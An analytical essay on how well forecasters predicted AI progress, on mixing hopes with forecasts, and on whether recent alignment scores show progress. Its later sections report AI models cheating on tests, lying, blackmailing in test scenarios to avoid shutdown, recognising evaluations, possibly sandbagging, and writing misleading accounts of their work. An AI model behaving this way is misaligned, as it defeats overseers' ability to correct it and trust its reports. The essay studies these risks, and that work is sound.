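The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof formally and may need several years to do so. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median LEAP expert was less sceptical than the surveyed researchers, but gave AI only a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040.

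According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* likewise reports that superforecasters in particular underestimated AI progress in an earlier tournament on existential risk.

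Scoring forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, however, biases the count toward underestimates. A benchmark record can rise but never fall, so a forecast that was too low may be proved wrong by the summer, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. For example, Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would have combined revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026. He concedes that this may be too high, but it can't yet be counted as an overestimate. This bias can't explain a FrontierMath score three times the forecast, or the results on questions that closed in 2025.

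Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but it was 12.6 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* similarly describes the 2025 forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much AI would preoccupy the public.

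### Why most of the errors were in one direction

Forecasters may have expected AI to develop gradually because they wanted society to have time to adjust. Some results fit wishful thinking. The only group that expected too much progress was company leaders, who profit from it. The overestimate of public concern also fits, since people who hope society will prepare for AI may be too quick to see signs that it is preparing.

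But hope is a poor explanation for the largest errors. Few people fear a computer that proves theorems, and many mathematicians would welcome one, yet the mathematics forecasts were off by decades. Todd underestimated benchmark scores while publicly warning that AGI could be near, so it seems unlikely that he was comforting himself with slow progress. He and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have had no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, though this was the prediction that a wish for gradual change was most likely to distort. Company leaders also had information about unreleased models, so their better forecasts need not have come from wanting fast progress.

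Todd's own explanation is that he relied too much on an older trend. AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued.

A halfway guess like this can miss by a lot. Suppose a measure had been doubling every seven months and now doubles every four, roughly the rates Williams gives for software tasks. Over eighteen months it would grow sixfold at the old rate and about twenty-threefold at the new one. A forecaster who splits the difference in the number of doublings expects it to grow about twelvefold, which is only half of what happens even though she allowed for acceleration.

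Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. He had not appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a year and adds two points for every later year will expect 10% three years after that. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 32%. (It must slow down eventually, because no score can exceed 100%.)

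Others can test this account by checking whether forecasters' errors shrink once they switch to the newer trend. Todd says his did after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, but he is only one forecaster, assessing himself, and his later forecasts also had less time to go wrong. Even so, this account explains the errors in hard mathematics, programming and revenue together, while hope would have to explain each separately.

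Forecasters who split the difference between an older series and a faster recent one may be cautious by habit, but hope can also affect which trend they choose. A person who dreads fast progress, for example, might find the older series more convincing for that reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show the same forecasters a series that has also accelerated but that nobody cares about, such as sales of an obscure machine part. If they split the difference there too, their caution is probably a general habit.

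The choice of questions explains some of the remaining pattern. People who write forecasting questions prefer benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered, because a benchmark on which every model scores 98% leaves nothing to predict. A score that starts at 2% has far more room to surprise people by rising than by falling. The five results in the table are also not fully independent. A single improvement in how companies train their models could raise mathematics and programming scores and also increase subscription sales, so the five misses may amount to one or two surprises. Someone who scored only the questions about jobs and public opinion would have concluded that forecasters expect too much of AI.

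The forecasts also depended on who answered. The 2025 survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, even though Todd considered himself more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. The two exercises may have scored the benchmark differently. If they did not, one group of forecasters expected much more than another from the same test, and any conclusion about "forecasters" depends on which group a writer picks.

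Of these explanations, reliance on an older trend has the most support. But correcting new forecasts for this is risky, because forecasters who have underestimated progress for two years may now rely on the faster trend just as it ends.

### Who gains from which forecast

People also have reasons to publish forecasts that they neither believe nor hope for. A company that forecasts AGI within five years can ask investors for more money than one that forecasts it within fifty, and a charity that forecasts a catastrophe within five years can make a more urgent appeal to donors. An early date is therefore weak evidence of whether its author is hopeful or afraid.

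Ambitious timelines have attracted research funding before. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later made his Human Brain Project one of its largest research programmes, but his team had not simulated a human brain by the end of 2019. Fear of a rival has also attracted funding. In response to the Fifth Generation computer project, which Japan's government began in 1982, American companies formed a research consortium and the US Defense Department launched a large programme. By 1992 the Japanese project had missed many of its goals, and some American computer scientists were privately admitting that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government support.

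Status can also discourage people from doubting a popular method. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of his day in 1965, colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. More recent critics of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, have been told to propose a working alternative. This demand is unreasonable because someone can be right that a method has limits without knowing how to overcome them. If every critic has to meet it, the public will hear mostly from people with plans for building AGI.

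Other motives favour later dates and milder claims. AI researchers who lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field failed to deliver on its promises, have good reason to avoid sounding excited. For a long time it was respectable to say that AGI was far away, and several of the field's best-known scientists said so. Universities and think tanks, by contrast, gain from stressing both the benefits and the dangers of a technology, because governments are most likely to seek their advice when both are great.

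Some forecasters say they have reasons for expecting AGI soon but cannot share them without helping others build it sooner. They could be right, since the physicists who first saw that an atomic bomb was possible had similar grounds for secrecy. But a person with no good reasons could make the same claim. These forecasters can at least publish their probabilities and state how much of their confidence rests on the undisclosed reasons, so that readers who don't trust them can discount that part.

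A forecaster's motives are a good reason to check how they arrived at a forecast, but they are very weak evidence of the size, or even the direction, of its error. Forecasters have so many possible motives that a critic can plausibly argue that almost any forecast is biased. In 2019, a sceptic could have listed the commercial reasons for predicting rapid progress and concluded that the predictions were inflated. But on Todd's scoring, the company leaders with the most to gain from such predictions later proved more accurate than the superforecasters, who had no obvious stake.

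### What would show that hope caused a forecast

Some of the experiments on price charts and card games would transfer easily to AI. A researcher could show a few hundred forecasters the same data on METR's time horizon and ask where it will stand in a year. A coin toss would decide whether each forecaster receives $200 if the time horizon passes a certain level or if it doesn't, and everyone would earn the same bonus for accuracy. But the result would apply only to small, short-term stakes, and feelings about the end of the world may affect forecasts differently from the hope of winning $200.

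In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang suggest, for example, asking people how positive or negative their first and latest encounters with the idea of advanced AI were, and checking whether those predict their present views better than the encounters in between. Such a study could reveal a pattern in how people form attitudes, but not whether those attitudes produced their forecasts.

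A panel such as LEAP could investigate this further without assigning hopes to its members. Its organisers would ask members how much they want each outcome before asking how likely it is, then compare the members' hopes with their forecasting errors once the results are known. Suppose that a benchmark reaches 50%, that members who wanted fast progress had predicted 35%, and that those who wanted slow progress had predicted 20%. Hope might explain the gap, but the enthusiasts might also follow the field more closely. The organisers could distinguish these explanations by looking at questions where progress was slower than expected. On those questions, the enthusiasts should still be closer to the truth than other members if they are better informed, but further from it if hope leads them to guess high.

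None of the surveys or scorings above contains this comparison. Brauner and colleagues asked about desirability but have no results to check the answers against. Todd's review, which does have results, doesn't measure what each forecaster wanted. LEAP already has much of what the study would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP has asked panellists twice about AI's impact on society by 2040, in the summer of 2025 and in its eighth wave of questions, along with dates for AGI and forecasts of METR's time horizon. The time-horizon forecasts can be checked within a year or so, but the forecasts of AI's impact on society, which are much closer to the question of a benign transition, cannot be checked until 2040.

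## Separating the hope, the plan and the forecast

A survey can ask people what they want and what they expect in separate questions. A forecaster working alone can make the same separation on paper before she looks at any trends. She writes down her hope (what she wants to happen), her plan (what people would have to do to bring it about) and her forecast (how probable she thinks it is). She needs to write each one out in full, because "AI will cure most diseases" could be any of the three.

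### From "if we do the work" to "it will go well"

Suppose she thinks a benign transition is very likely as long as AI companies first do certain safety work. With invented numbers, her forecast looks like this:

| | Chance of this case | Chance of a good outcome in this case | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies do the safety work | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Companies do not do it | 40% | 40% | 16% |
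| Total | 100% | | 70% |

Her forecast is 70%. The 90% figure is the chance that things go well if companies carry out her plan. If she spends her days on safety work, she may come to take that work for granted and shorten "it will probably go well if we do the work" to "it will probably go well". She would then overstate her own forecast by 20 points, which is the 40% chance that companies skip the work multiplied by the 50 points the work adds.

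Pessimists can make the same mistake. Someone who assumes companies will skip the work will report a 60% chance of a bad outcome, twice the 30% from the full calculation.

The condition should be an action that someone can check. "If we solve alignment, it will go well" is nearly circular. "If every leading AI company lets an outside team inspect its training by the end of 2027" is a better condition, because in 2028 people can find out whether it happened. The forecaster can then argue about how much the inspections would help.

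### What four texts claim to be

Four widely read texts about the future of AI mix hopes, plans and forecasts in different proportions. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes "what a world with powerful AI might look like if everything goes right", which is a hope. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls that world a dream and explains that he wanted "to give people something inspiring to fight for".

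The 2024 essay also contains what Amodei calls "my predictions", and his confidence in them varies widely. He thinks maybe half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He also imagines poor countries' economies growing by 20% a year, twice the rate of several East Asian economies in the late twentieth century, but calls this "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". He considers the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". Combining all of this into one forecast for the next decade would misrepresent his view.

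Near the end of the essay, he comes closest to presenting the hope as a forecast when he writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, at least "as a statistical tendency". Earlier, he had described the link from technology and economic development to democracy and peace as "a very loose trend" with frequent backsliding, and he gives no reason in between to think the trend is stronger.

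Amodei also later omitted one of his conditions. In 2024 he counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he assumed for the purposes of the essay would come reasonably soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". He may think powerful AI is now so close that the two periods nearly coincide, and "could" still allows for failure. But someone who reads only the later sentence will count the years from 2026.

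Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't say whether his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is a hope, a plan or a forecast. The essay opens with a claim about the present, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and closes with a wish: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." In between, Altman forecasts that 2026 will likely bring systems that can come up with new insights, and that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. His plan is to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

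Altman gives no probability that the first step of this plan will succeed, yet his most reassuring forecasts depend on it. He expects living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable", which is hard to imagine if companies build superintelligence without solving alignment. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to convince readers everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a much friendlier response from a pro-growth newsletter, also argues that Altman means to persuade as well as inform, starting with his title. An essay meant to persuade can still contain accurate forecasts, but readers have to work out for themselves what those forecasts depend on.

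*AI 2027* is a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with one ending in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) state that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is "predictive accuracy". That description fits the race ending better than the slowdown ending. They wrote the race ending one period at a time without aiming for any particular result, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful way things could end. They explain in a footnote that the slowdown was harder to write because they were trying to steer it to a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

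The slowdown ending in *AI 2027* is therefore a possible route to something its writers hoped for. Readers can use it to think about what would have to happen, but they can learn very little from it about how likely that route is. The reviewer in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the race is the only realistic path of the two and that the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

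Even the race ending is easy to mistake for a stronger forecast than it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the scenario as roughly their mode, meaning the single most likely version of events, and their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. A most likely year can still be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, then 16%, 14%, 12% and 10% for the next four years, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 84% chance that AGI will arrive in some other year, or never, and her median is 2030. (These percentages are invented.)

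*We Must Pace the Frontier* is mainly a plan. Amodei proposes "a three-step plan with the goal of pacing the frontier", by which he means slowing the improvement of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. In the first step, AI companies host outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

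His forecast for the plan is conditional. He thinks slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gained even a year or two and companies used the time to advance alignment. This corresponds to the 90% in the invented example. Where he argues for the plan, he gives no equivalent of the 60%, though he warns that some steps may be much harder than others.

In the essay, Amodei also worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He gives a time frame but does not say how probable he thinks this is, and being capable of a takeover is different from carrying one out. Readers would need a probability from him, as they would from Altman, before treating the worry as a forecast.

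### How much a forecaster can control

People building AI can reasonably answer the charge of wishful thinking by pointing out that they can affect the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl accept the general point. When someone has real influence over an event, they write, the rule that desires should not affect expectations no longer applies. A runner who wants to win, for example, can assume that the wish will make her train harder, so she is right to expect success a little more.

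In the earlier example, suppose that the forecaster and her colleagues want a good outcome so badly that the chance of companies doing the safety work rises from 60% to 70%. Her forecast should then rise from 70% to 75%. She has no reason to raise the 90%, because wanting the safety work to succeed does not improve its methods. If extra effort would improve them too, she should include that effort in her description of the work.

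A laboratory can therefore claim part of this exemption. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of building AI depend on what developers and societies choose to do, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Anthropic controls how it trains its models and whether it releases them, but it does not control its rivals and cannot be sure that careful training will be enough.

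Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good outcome requires five companies to do their safety work, and that each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all five do it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If one company raises its own chance to 100%, the chance that all five do it rises only to 66%. A company that concluded "it will go well" from "we will do our part" would be ignoring the chance that at least one of the other four doesn't do its work.

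Amodei answers that good practices spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he told new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and that those companies often became more interested in the practice. If one company's example raised each of the others from 90% to 95%, the chance that all five do the work would reach 81%. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race. If that pressure lowered each of the others to 85%, the chance would fall to 52%, below the initial 59%. Whether Anthropic's influence justifies more optimism therefore depends on which effect is larger, and anecdotes about recruitment are not enough to determine that.

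There is some evidence that the influence is real. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that after Amodei published his plan, Altman said OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators. By November 2026 Anthropic had begun working with evaluators of its own. Mowshowitz welcomes this but writes that the companies are not giving the evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. By his account, Anthropic has only partly carried out even the step it fully controlled.

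Governments have more control because they can require every company in their territory to do the work. But they cannot require it abroad, and no law can guarantee that a safety method works. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times newspaper attacked the proposal as a way to preserve American dominance, and he concludes that the plan isn't going to happen. Two months later, Amodei could point to a White House accord that supported steps similar to embedded evaluators, and to a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Neither amounts to a coordinated slowdown. Someone who had given the plan a 5% chance in September would have had reason to raise that estimate, though probably not by much.

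An onlooker's own wish should add almost nothing to her forecast. She should still take other people's wishes into account, since a laboratory that wants to avoid a catastrophe will probably try harder to do so than one that doesn't care. But she can overestimate how much the laboratory controls, just as its chief executive can. Krizan and Windschitl distinguish this inflated sense of control from desirability bias, and note that people can have it about others as well as themselves. In the extreme case, which the psychologist Ellen Langer studied in the 1970s, people believe they can influence pure chance.

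The word "we" often hides this error. When Amodei writes that "we" can make the risks very small, he could mean Anthropic, the AI industry or humanity. Altman says at one point that his "we" is the whole industry, but elsewhere he writes that "we" will figure out new things to do and that "we" need to solve the safety issues. A reviewer can replace each "we" with the name of whoever would have to act. "Anthropic can make the risks very small" is a much stronger claim than "Anthropic, its rivals and the governments of the United States and China can make the risks very small if they all cooperate", and the second version makes clear how many things could go wrong.

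Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's systems. But he finds no argument that care will be enough for much more powerful ones. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find that out in time. To count this promise as protection, a forecaster would need to know what evidence would make Anthropic stop, who would judge that evidence, and how likely it is to appear before the damage is done.

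Someone can also believe that people can control the outcome without trusting the laboratories to do so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not want the industry to police itself. In his view, a forecast that relies on the companies' good intentions leaves out the incentives most likely to defeat those intentions.

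### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast about AI may affect what companies and governments do, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks this makes predictions a form of power. In a 2026 interview with The Irish Times, she called predictions guesses and said they are "wishful" because people's desires influence their outlook. She had also written that week that "the future doesn’t get predicted – it gets produced", and that prophets impose their view of it on everyone else.

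Her claim that predictions are wishful is broader than the evidence supports. In the card experiments, for example, wanting an outcome had almost no effect on the probabilities people gave. She also argues that estimates of AI catastrophe vary so widely that forecasters must be clueless. One group put the chance of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity at 30.5% by 2200, and another put extinction at 0.38% by the end of this century. Some of that gap comes from asking about different events and dates. Her point about power does not depend on either claim, because even an accurate and unbiased forecast can change what people do.

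A reassuring forecast can lead people to take fewer precautions. Suppose a respected institute announces a 90% chance of a benign transition, and governments relax so much that the chance of companies doing the safety work falls from 60% to 40%. With the other figures from the first example unchanged, the real chance of a good outcome is then 60%. If the institute had announced 30% instead, alarm might have raised the chance of the work to 80%, and the real chance of a good outcome would also have been 80%. In both cases, people's reaction to the forecast would have moved the real chance further from it.

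If the institute knew how people would respond, it could look for a forecast that remains correct after everyone has heard it. If the chance of the work falls in a straight line between those two cases, that forecast is 67.5%, because it would lead to a 55% chance of the work and therefore a 67.5% chance of a good outcome. In practice nobody knows how the public and governments will respond, and alarm does not reliably lead to precautions. Véliz thinks panic over forecasts of doom increases the danger, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to anyone who promises safety.

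Altman's promise to adopt evaluators doesn't clearly show that alarm worked as intended, because OpenAI might have accepted them without Amodei's essay. Altman said that slowing down had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer.

Kokotajlo and colleagues deny mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" If their scenario frightened governments into preventing it, they would get the outcome they hoped for, but their forecast would be wrong.

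A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by publishing conditional forecasts, which in the invented example are 90% if companies do the safety work and 40% if they do not. Those figures remain correct whether the institute announces 30%, 67.5% or 90%, because the announcement changes only whether companies do the work. They also show how much the work improves the odds, which a single figure of 70% does not.

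Conditional forecasts have weaknesses too. A panic might lead companies to rush the safety work and do it badly, which would lower the 90%. Journalists may report one figure and leave out its condition. Whoever chooses the conditions still has some of the power that concerns Véliz. For example, an AI company might compare a careful race with a reckless one and never estimate what would happen if governments stopped the race. A reviewer can ask for that third estimate.

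Conditions also make it harder to explain away a failed forecast. Someone who predicted a catastrophe that didn't happen can claim that her warning prevented it, and an optimist can claim after a catastrophe that nobody followed the plan. Both excuses are harder to use if the forecaster said beforehand what would count as doing the work. But if companies do the work, nobody will find out whether 40% was the right figure for a world in which they didn't.

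## Choosing which trends count

After writing down what she predicts and on what conditions, a forecaster should list every data series that bears on the outcome before she checks which way any of them has moved. If she sees the charts first, she will find it easy to think of reasons why the welcome trends matter most.

### Listing the series

Suppose she wants to know whether AI companies can keep their models doing what people intend. In late 2026 she could list at least eight series:

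- misalignment scores from the companies' own tests
- misbehaviour in real use, as a share of everything a company monitors
- serious incidents, such as AI agents breaking into another organisation's systems
- results from outside testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI)
- honesty, including how often models invent facts or claim to have finished work they haven't
- resistance to misuse, including "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards
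- evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can change how it behaves
- monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning

A forecast that the transition to transformative AI will be benign needs to include trends in capabilities, jobs and governments' preparations as well as in model behavior, because well-behaved models could still leave most people worse off.

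She should also write down which direction would be good news for each trend, which is harder than it sounds. Reported incidents can rise because models behave worse or because companies look harder for them. A fall in measured evaluation awareness is good news if models have stopped recognising tests, but bad news if they recognise them as often as before and have only stopped writing it down.

Naming a series before seeing the results makes its improvement stronger evidence. Suppose each of eight independent series has an 80% chance of improving this year if alignment is sound and a 50% chance if it isn't. If a forecaster names one series in advance and it improves, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, which raises a 50% belief in sound alignment to 62%. If she instead waits for the results and reports that at least one of the eight improved, the ratio is (1 − 0.2⁸) ÷ (1 − 0.5⁸), or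 about 1.004, and her belief should rise from 50% to only 50.1%.

She learns most by reporting all eight series. A series that fails to improve has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so she multiplies together a factor of 1.6 for each series that improves and 0.4 for each that doesn't.

| Series that improved | Likelihood ratio | Belief in sound alignment, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 43 | 98% |
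| 7 of 8 | 10.7 | 91% |
| 6 of 8 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 of 8 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.17 | 14% |

If five series improve, a forecaster can truthfully write that most indicators are getting better. But that result is slight evidence against sound alignment, which would have produced six or seven improvements on average.

These ratios assume that the eight series move independently. If a single change in training methods moves all eight together, eight improvements are no more evidence than one, and the ratio is 1.6 instead of 43. The ratios also depend heavily on the 50% figure, which should be higher for someone who thinks that badly aligned models would also improve for now. Whether such models would improve is the main dispute about the best-known hopeful trend.

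### Leike's case

In January 2026, Jan Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He had been worried at the start of 2025. AI companies had started to rely much more on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by having it practise tasks and rewarding its successes. Some of the resulting models behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the models he mentions would blackmail people in test scenarios to prevent their own shutdown. Leike wrote an internal memo about the problem, which he now says has not aged well.

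Leike changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing. A researcher gives one AI model, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor plays out the scenario with the target model and tries to get it to misbehave. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and rates the target's behaviour. Leike calls this measure of alignment very imperfect but the best so far.

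He compares Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, with Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) and Opus 4.5 (24 November). Misalignment fell at each step. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. He says fixed test sets, anecdotes and users' impressions match the audits. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to essentially zero in tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, after Anthropic trained its models specifically against it.

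Leike also checked whether the models behaved well only because they recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers examined the models' internal workings to estimate how much this evaluation awareness mattered. For Opus 4.5, they found a set of training data that was causing a lot of it and removed that data. If awareness had been hiding serious misbehaviour, the model should have looked worse afterwards, but the finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that awareness had a minor effect compared with the progress. This was not a clean experiment, because other parts of the training may have changed at the same time. He also says he can't speak for other companies' models.

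This selection of evidence is better than most. Leike names his main measure, explains why he prefers it, and reports that his team spent much of 2025 on overseeing tasks whose answers are hard to judge, with little progress. He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", and that with superhuman models the work would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". But he gives no figures for the anecdotes and impressions. The series covers only six months and starts with a model whose early versions had shown record rates of deception. Anthropic fixed most of that deception before release.

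Rinehart (2026) draws a broader conclusion from the same scores in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that competition has pushed AI companies towards alignment by giving them a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. He mentions progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then calls Elon Musk's company xAI "a different story altogether". But xAI competes in the same market, so this exception is a problem for his argument. The scores also don't show whether competition or Anthropic's own research priorities produced the improvement.

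Rinehart also quotes Leike as saying there is solid evidence that "we can manage these misalignments while scaling up". The next word in Leike's sentence was "RL" (reinforcement learning), so his claim was about one kind of training. Without that word, it sounds like a claim about AI progress in general. Rinehart does warn that the trend may not hold when models become ten times as capable, but his headline doesn't reflect this warning.

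### Are the scores accurate?

Anthropic uses automated audits to improve its models as well as to measure them. Rinehart quotes Leike calling the audit scores the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that researchers can try changes and keep those that improve the score. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that people optimise tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure.

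Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations, both inside and outside the 40% that an audit covers. Training cuts misbehaviour to 1% in the audited situations and changes nothing elsewhere. The rate measured by the audit falls by 90%, but the overall rate falls by only 36%, from 10% to 6.4%.

Leike's other evidence is a partial answer, since nobody can train directly on users' impressions. Anthropic also claims in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 that there is little significant risk of this kind. Anthropic could give outsiders a better answer by publishing separate scores for scenarios that its alignment researchers had never seen or used.

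Evaluation awareness also inflates the scores somewhat. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test and repeated the audits. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their finding that some misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, while other tests changed little. He agrees with Anthropic that awareness isn't distorting the results much yet, but he expects it to become harder to detect as recognising a test becomes automatic and models mention it less.

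Anthropic also acknowledges in its *Risk Report* of August 2026 that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its assessment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company is also concerned that a model could deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous capabilities. The reliability of a check like Leike's therefore depends on how well researchers can tell when a model has recognised a test.

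Some experienced users have also seen far more misbehaviour than the scores suggest. Anthropic described Opus 4.5 as "broadly well-aligned" at release. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, gave the model a small research project that involved reproducing a published result. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that it often skipped substantial parts of the work without saying so, although models typically admitted this at once if he asked whether they had followed all the instructions. He also reports that models often cheated on very hard tasks and wrote misleading accounts of what they had done.

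Greenblatt had other AI models review the work, and these accounts sometimes convinced them, even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for. Runs with cheating accomplished less but could look better to the reviewer. The judge in an automated audit is also an AI model reading another model's output, so it could make the same mistake.

Greenblatt suggests several reasons for the gap between his experience and Anthropic's descriptions. He gives models unusually long and difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. Anthropic may have fitted its training too closely to its own measures and its employees' experience, and it may have commercial reasons to understate problems. He acknowledges that his own evidence is also selective, because he works where these failures are most common. He and Leike agree that recent models have improved, since he found Opus 4.6 better than Opus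 4.5, but they disagree about how well the models behave now.

### What accurate scores would prove

Even if the scores are accurate, they may be weak evidence about whether alignment will succeed in the end. Many people who expect it to fail also expected it to go well at first, because they think current methods will stop working only when models become too capable for people to check. On that view, a series might have a 75% chance of improving this year even if alignment is unsound. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 1.6 to about 1.07 for one improvement, and from 43 to 1.7 for eight out of eight.

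Greenblatt's predictions show that the two sides may disagree little about the near future. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the misbehaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, and 45% that it would be almost gone. But he thought similar misbehaviour would very probably persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about the right answer. If an optimist had given a 90% chance of a great reduction, seeing one would favour the optimist's view over Greenblatt's by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

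Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) returns to three dangers he described at the start of 2024. Because he had already written down probabilities, he could see how the good news had changed them. He had given a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from models that become misaligned just by learning to predict text, and has since cut this to 1–5%. He had given 10–15% to reinforcement learning bringing out a malicious personality. Researchers have seen this happen, but only in cases that were easy to detect, often because the model wrote its bad intentions into its reasoning.

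Hubinger gave the largest of his three estimates, 20–25%, to training models to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, as in running a business. Such training could reward them for gathering money and power, and for hiding their aims from anyone who might change them. He thinks companies have done too little of this training for the problem to have appeared. He calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried, because the evidence so far has lowered only the smallest of the three estimates.

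Optimists can reply that every new generation of models that stays aligned rules out some of the ways critics could have been right. Suppose someone gives even odds that current methods never fail or that they fail at one of the next ten generations, with each of the ten equally likely. After three generations without a failure, the chance that the methods never fail rises from 50% to 59%. This change is modest, and a critic who expected failure only with superhuman models would not change her mind.

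So the value of the trend depends partly on whether the hard part has started. Leike and Hubinger think it hasn't, because people can still read and check what models do. Boaz Barak is less sure, and writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models have arguably passed the level at which human supervision alone can reliably keep them safe. Yet alignment has kept improving, he writes, partly because researchers can use models to monitor one another. If he is right, the recent scores deserve more weight, because they have tested something that critics doubted. He adds that this works only because models do not seem to scheme or collude much. If they began to, researchers would struggle even to measure alignment.

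Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the optimist who left his AI safety job, relies less on any one score. Transformer quotes him as saying that alignment is easier than expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since new models need a lot of capital and improve slowly during training, and capabilities have so far increased very smoothly. A sudden jump in capabilities might refute this argument, but a year of bad misalignment scores would not. Anthropic writes in the limitations of its own risk assessment that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

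### How the series moved in 2026

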